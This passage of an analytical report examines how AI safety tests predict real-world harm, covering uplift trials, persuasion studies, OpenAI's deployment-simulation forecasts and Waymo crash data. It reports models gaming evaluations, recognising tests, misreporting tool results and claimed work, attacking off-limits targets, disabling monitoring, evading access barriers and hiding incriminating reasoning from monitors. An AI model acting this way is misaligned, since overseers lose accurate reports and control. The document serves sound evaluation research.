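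A later analysis by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND puts more of the blame on the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one task in which participants had to choose materials from a list before doing any manual work. Sixty people with AI requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several items, only some of them right, and according to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the wrong method.

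That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the manual part, and 12 of them (41%) did. This is about twice the 21% success rate that the original count of 56 implied. Lack of manual skill therefore seems to have been less of a barrier than it first appeared, although nobody can know whether the people who chose the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones.

Mistakes by the models, and not only participants' lack of manual skill, contributed to the gap between written and practical results, so newer models that give better advice could help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written prompts. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

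More uplift would not translate directly into more harm, either. To cause harm, a person also needs a motive, money and access to equipment, none of which the trial measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found an uplift ratio of 5. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can check this judgement against a record of outcomes, but it is one of the few attempts to connect an uplift ratio to harm.

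### Political persuasion

Studies of persuasion usually test models on people directly. Participants talk with a model that argues for some position, and researchers compare their opinions before and after the conversation, or with those of a control group. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. In one experiment, AI raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

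The donations are evidence that AI can change people's behaviour and not just their survey answers. But the participants had agreed to these conversations, and outside a study, people can avoid or leave a chatbot conversation meant to change their minds.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied a less obvious form of influence over a longer period. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same before having one openly persuasive conversation.

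| Treatment | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument about exposure is sensible. If one user in 20 chose to have such a conversation, and it moved them as much as it did the participants, the average change across all users would be about 1 point.

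But the figures of 1 and 21 points don't measure how much a laboratory effect shrinks in the field, because the two treatments differed in more than their setting. One was covert and depended on users raising the topic, while the other was open and kept to the topic for a whole conversation. Covert persuasion might be weak because it has to be subtle, because the topic rarely comes up, or because people pay less attention to it. An experiment that offered people an openly persuasive chatbot and let them decide whether to use it would test the effect of setting more directly.

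Small effects can also matter on a large scale. A 1-point shift among millions of voters could decide a close election. And eight weeks is a short time compared with how long some people will use these systems.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not translated to the real world, where there is no evidence of AI persuasion. This apparent absence fits the small covert effect, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect and, without a control group, hard to separate from everything else that changes opinions.

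Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured a safeguard by its effect on people in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to argue for the theory substantially increased belief in it. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

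Testing only the models' replies would not have shown how much the instruction changed beliefs. However, participants were assigned these conversations, so the absolute reduction in false beliefs would be smaller among the public. If one person in 20 had such a conversation, with or without the safeguard, the average reduction would be one-twentieth of that in the experiment. The relative reduction would be the same if the people who chose to talk about conspiracies responded as the participants did. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory could also leave out the instruction to be accurate, and the safeguard would then have no effect.

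### When trials are slower than model releases

Developers can raise the serious objection that a trial takes so long that its results describe a model they have already replaced. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, whereas Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to some of them partway through, so the result does not describe a fixed set of models.

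Outdated safety results are most dangerous when they are reassuring. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced models, and Rodriguez and colleagues have since given a specific reason to expect more uplift from newer ones. A company that cited the 5.2% and 6.6% as evidence that its current model is safe would be relying on results that depended on older models' mistakes.

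An old trial can still be good evidence about a test. Active Site's trial showed that models could beat experts on written questions without giving novices a large practical advantage, so developers can't infer practical uplift from any model's high score alone. The gap between scores and practical uplift will change as models improve, and developers need new trials to track it.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year, and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar but more formal. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores:

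U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point increase in that score. They would then estimate uplift for a new model from its scores, and run a human trial only for spot checks or when the estimate was worryingly high.

This is the multi-trial approach from medicine, and it needs the same kind of data. At two trials a year, reaching medicine's suggested minimum of ten would take five years, and by then the early results might no longer apply. Researchers could speed this up by testing several models in each trial, which METR considers straightforward once the participants are in place. However, results from the same trial share its tasks and setting, so they are less informative than results from separate trials.

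A trial can cost about as much as a benchmark. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out risk once models outscore the experts. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well.

Developers can also correct some errors without waiting for a trial. In the medical example, about half of the lost accuracy came from differences that a test could reproduce with real users' messages and longer conversations. Developers could use such a test to check quickly whether an update reduces that part of the loss, and save trials for the part that depends on people's decisions.

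A slow trial may not match real misuse even when its models are current. METR says it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find a mistake. A determined attacker might spend longer learning to use the models or build better tools around them. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

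Tests run before release can also understate danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The laboratory and persuasion results are therefore a poor reason to discount every alarming test score by a fixed amount.

METR's plan to check benchmarks with later trials depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial shows too much uplift in a model that a company hosts itself, the company can strengthen its safeguards within months. But if the company has published the model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the old version.

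## Forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

A developer can check whether a test predicts a model's behaviour in use by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, releasing it, and counting how often it does. This is faster than running experiments with people, which take months. OpenAI did this for several ChatGPT models in 2025 and 2026, and its results are the most direct evidence so far on the question.

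### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, replays real past conversations with a model that is not yet public. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
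3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, and a language model (GPT-5 Thinking) grades the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used GPT-5 only as a starting point for forecasting the behaviour of the other three, and they made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine cover the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that it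 hasn't.

The conversations are a random sample of real ones, so the mix of requests is about right without reweighting, unless users change what they ask for. The method replays only one reply, so it can't capture how a user would respond to the new model over a long conversation. But in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The forecasts also exclude ChatGPT business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around a model can affect its behaviour as much as the model itself does. In the paper's experiment with three models, telling the models to help users check an answer raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect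 on another's. A company that puts GPT-5.4 inside its own product therefore can't assume it will get the failure rates OpenAI forecast for ChatGPT.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. The median error was 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

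That correlation is high mostly because some failures are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 in 100,000 replies, so any forecast that distinguished the common failures from the rare ones would do well. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

The researchers tested this more formally by checking which forecast gave the real counts a higher probability. The simulation did better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an advantage). The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

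| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

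The first three forecasts were very good. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that an assumption of no change would have missed. The last three were bad. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. The forecast implied an 85% reduction from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate more than tripled.

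To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The resulting rates should have matched the real ones, but for the worst categories they did not. The largest errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since fixed. The improved version still needs to be checked against a later release.

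The simulation did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The researchers replayed the same conversations with the old and new models, so any bias that affected both equally cancelled out. They compared the results with those from the hard prompts OpenAI normally uses in its safety reports, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

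Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero and a tie counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7. Also, nobody can know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. For changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better, but by less than 92% against 54% suggests.

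The GPT-5.4 results above come from the second of two sets of forecasts. The researchers registered the first set in March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered the second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The first set did not clearly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The second set did better than the hard prompts, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047 once the team corrected a mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says this result should not count as confirmation. In its summary, OpenAI calls the predictions pre-registered without mentioning the update.

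### Reductions on hard prompts and in live traffic

The same data show how a reduction on a test compares with the reduction that followed in use. This table gives the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in the eight categories where GPT-5.2 did better on the hard prompts.

| Category | Hard prompts | Change on hard prompts | Live rate per 100,000 | Change in live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −23% |
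| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent crime | 16.3% to 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent crime | 4.1% to 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 to 24.9 | +26% |
| Other sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 to 11.4 | +1% |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −9% |

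The live rate fell in five of the eight categories, each time by a smaller percentage than on the hard prompts. Some of these live changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The self-harm rates, for example, rest on about ten flagged replies for each model. But the increase in sexual content, from roughly 106 flagged replies to 177, is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer that reported only the 41% reduction on the test would have misled users.

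The contrast was even starker in the next release, GPT-5.4, where the failure rate on hard prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero while the live rate fell by 14%.

Treating each category in each release as one observation gives a rough version of the trial-level comparison from medicine. On a logarithmic scale, changes in the failure rate on the hard prompts explain about 35% of the variation in live changes (R² of 0.35, excluding four cases with a test rate of zero). Halving the failure rate on the hard prompts goes with a live rate only about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change but not its size, with an R² of about 0.3 on the same cases. Both R² values are imprecise because many of the counts are small and the data cover only three changes of model.

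One reason for the gap is how developers choose hard prompts. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 100 of 10,000 real conversations, but both fail in only 50 conversations. A test built from the old model's 100 failures would show a 50% reduction in failures, because it leaves out the 50 conversations in which only the new model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that older models do worse on jailbreak tests partly because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

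The October 2025 update to GPT-5 mostly fits the same pattern, since OpenAI's tests overstated the live improvement in two of the three areas it reported. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows uneven results on other subjects. The failure rate on hard prompts about threatening hate fell only from 22.0% to 20.9%, and the rate for extremism rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. The live reductions of 65% to 80% therefore apply only to the three areas that OpenAI set out to improve.

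### Changes while the model stays the same

Live failure rates also vary from week to week under a single model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that, in a typical category, rates varied more within one release than between consecutive releases. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release, so some of the variation within a release may come from those adjustments rather than from users.

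Failure rates can vary from week to week, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Suppose the old model's weekly failure rate ranged from 10 to 20 in 100,000, and the new model's rate is 12 in 100,000 in its first week. That is a 40% reduction from the old model's worst week but a 20% increase from its best. OpenAI's study has a similar mismatch in periods, with GPT-5.2 data running from 11 December to the end of January and GPT-5.4 data covering two weeks in March.

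A developer can avoid the problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same weeks, or by replaying the same conversations with both. If it has only figures from before and after the release, it should at least publish the weekly rates, so readers can see whether the claimed reduction is larger than the usual week-to-week variation.

### Forecasts from public conversations

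Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The OpenAI researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower live failure rate, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

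A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but it cannot confirm that a rate has halved. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 for the old model and 5 in 100,000 for the new one, the new model's forecast could be as high as 12.2 in 100,000. Replaying the same conversations with both models would cancel some of this error, but given the 63.9% figure, much of it would probably remain.

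*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a blog post, reports larger errors for the same approach than the paper does. For categories concerning the model's own conduct, the average error is 3.6, or 4.0 if the grader can't see the model's reasoning, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in the paper. The post covers the paper's three models plus o3 and GPT-5. Its 19 categories also differ slightly from the paper's, adding biological risks and leaving out sexual content involving minors and statements by the model that it is being tested. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences in error to the extra models.

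Forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misstating tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They say the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across eight categories that include all six, unless they averaged the two figures differently, so the 37 is better treated as a sign of a serious problem than as a precise estimate. The problem is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

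They also used WildChat to compare companies, replaying 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement may not show that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when much is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may itself depend largely on everyday faults such as making things up. If so, the two methods agree because they measure the same common failures, and neither result is much evidence about rare ones.

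### When a model recognises a test

A test can also give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. The OpenAI researchers used three methods to measure this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, on real conversations and a range of safety and capability tests.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, says that the conversation is a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
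| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| The model reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, for example.

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not that it usually noticed tests or behaved differently when it did. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The other two rows are more worrying because the model brought up testing without being asked.

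Because of evaluation awareness, a new model may misbehave less than its predecessor only during tests. Suppose the old model misbehaves 10% of the time everywhere, while the new one misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If the new model recognises every test, its developer will measure an 80% reduction that users don't experience. Nobody has shown that any published reduction is wrong to this extent, but a developer can't rule it out using only tests that the model recognises.

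Test results can also overstate the danger. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes a UK AISI experiment that gave the model a difficult hacking exercise with simulated internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the experiment overstates the danger. UK AISI did not yet know whether this was why, and noted that in past incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described part of their environment as simulated before attacking real targets.

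### Simulating agents

Replaying conversations is harder with agents because the files they changed and the services they used are no longer in the same state. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of past tool use. When a judge was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the second model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

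In September 2026, OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. OpenAI counted severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The table shows the result alongside results from some of OpenAI's purpose-built tests of the same models.

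| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces, with standard instructions on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
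| Severe misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The relative reduction was smallest in the most realistic setting, but realism may not be the reason, because the tests measure different behaviours. The absolute reductions differed far more than the relative ones. Astra attacked the off-limits service 55 percentage points less often than Sol, but its rate of severe misbehaviour on staff tasks was only 0.07 points lower, or about 72 fewer cases per 100,000 tasks.

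The 53% reduction is based on 34 flagged tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Evaluation awareness is one reason to be careful even with that range. It appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI found a slightly larger reduction, 57%, after leaving out the tasks in which either model showed signs of it. This suggests that the awareness Astra wrote down didn't inflate the estimate, but Astra may also have been aware in other tasks without writing it down.

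The other is that OpenAI's monitor identifies misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the company found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor caught a hypothetical 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 57, a reduction of 38% rather than 53%. OpenAI would need to know the real detection rates to be sure of the 53% figure. OpenAI describes the result as an extra signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

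Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%, a reduction of more than 99%. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, given its high evaluation awareness and the short time available for testing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). As models get better at recognising tests, reductions on purpose-built tests become weaker evidence of reduced real-world risk, which makes checks against real traffic more valuable.

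### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can count only the failures that occur in the conversations it replays. A run of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. If a new model halved that rate, the chance would fall to about 5%, and either model would most likely show no failures. Yet across a billion real conversations, the same change would prevent about 50 failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

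The lowest detectable rate is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because an audit needs several examples to reveal a pattern. An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common failure, before the release of GPT-5.1.

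One remedy is to replay a larger share of the risky conversations, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. If 1% of conversations account for 90% of severe failures, drawing half the sample from that 1% makes severe failures appear about 45 times as often as in a random sample. This works only if researchers know in advance which conversations are risky. It also doesn't help with failures that arise from abilities the old model lacked, since users won't yet have made the requests that trigger them.

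In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from failures too unlikely to observe. For each prompt in a test, they estimate the probability that the model would produce a harmful output, even if it almost never does. They then look at how the highest probability among n prompts, p_max(n), grows with n. They treat log(−log p_max(n)) as falling linearly with log n, so they can fit a line to a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

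Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one in a million (10^6) chance of producing instructions for a chemical weapon, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of a million about one in 60. A developer that saw no failures while testing 10,000 prompts could therefore still expect failures after release.

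Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. The method depends on the trend in the test results continuing and on the test prompts coming from the same population as real ones. The second condition is doubtful for deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for the riskiest prompt instead of drawing one at random. Still, developers can use the method to compare two models on failures that neither has yet produced.

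### What the graders count

The live rates in this section measure how often a grader flagged a reply, not how often injuries, deaths or losses occurred. Many of the failures harm nobody. Calculator hacking, which produced the worst forecast, mostly means that the model does a sum in a browser and the user wrongly believes it searched the web. In OpenAI's figures, each case of calculator hacking adds one to its category's count, just as each reply that encourages a suicidal person adds one to the count for its own category.

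Graders can also make mistakes, especially when what they are looking for is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found all of these but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce about as many false alarms as true cases. Even experts disagree about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated replies to people in distress for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. For its live figures, OpenAI used a newer model than GPT-4o as the baseline.

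If the graders are right, the October 2025 update cut bad replies about self-harm by 65%. How many people it protected depends on what they would have done after reading a worse reply, which OpenAI did not measure. Some might have ignored the reply or called a friend, and a few might have died. The update could have prevented far less than 65% of the harm if it mostly corrected minor lapses, such as leaving out a helpline number, or more than 65% if it mostly corrected replies that would have pushed someone towards suicide.

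## Records of real harm and what they can calibrate

To learn how much harm a lower failure rate prevents, researchers need a count of the harm and a measure of how much people used the system. Researchers have both for road traffic, because police have recorded crashes for decades and governments estimate how far people drive. US companies that run driverless cars must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

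### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
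| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row represents about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The last row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, so any dispute has to be about the human baseline.

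Waymo builds the baseline from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, a method described in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Finally, it adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%.

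It's also easy to count the wrong unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to as well. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

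The reduction also varies by place, from 71% in Phoenix to 90% in San Francisco. It is larger in San Francisco because the human baseline there is more than three times as high, even though Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile there (0.67 against 0.56). The reduction varies by type of crash too. It is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Where front-to-rear collisions are a larger share of human crashes, the overall reduction would probably be lower than 82%.

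### What is disputed about the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies were reporting contacts far too minor for a human driver to mention to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each contact.

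The comparison between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers depends on which incidents are counted. Waymo's cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing those figures directly would make Waymo's rate 83% higher. The researchers judged that only 64 of the 372 incidents might have been reported to the police, which gives Waymo a rate of 1.28, 68% lower than that of human drivers. They acknowledge that their coding is subjective, but it agrees fairly well with the incident reports. Across all companies, those reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable and 16% of those they did not.

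Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but their human baseline was much lower, at 1.49 crashes per million miles compared with Waymo's 3.77. The absolute reductions therefore differ widely, at 1.2 and 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. In San Francisco, the two baselines are 1.27 and 6.71. Teoh and colleagues studied earlier years, did not adjust for unreported human crashes, and averaged over the whole urban area instead of giving extra weight to the dense districts where Waymo drives. The close match in percentage reductions is reassuring, but the 81% is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 68% to 89%.

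Another objection is that a driverless car is often empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved and airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

The human baseline also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This makes it suitable for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but not for deciding whether its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Car age distorts the comparison less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

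Cheap robotaxis could also increase traffic, but at Waymo's crash rates, injury crashes would increase only if the company added more than five miles of driving for every human-driven mile it replaced.

### Why deaths need more miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who at the time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles needed with no deaths is

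n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95% and R at 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the true rate were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

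Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough for the first of these calculations, but only if nobody has died. The company does not list deaths separately. It groups them with serious injuries and says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. On similar roads in the same areas, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 such crashes on average, and none about a third of the time. The higher baseline reduces the distance needed to about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it can't establish how many fewer.

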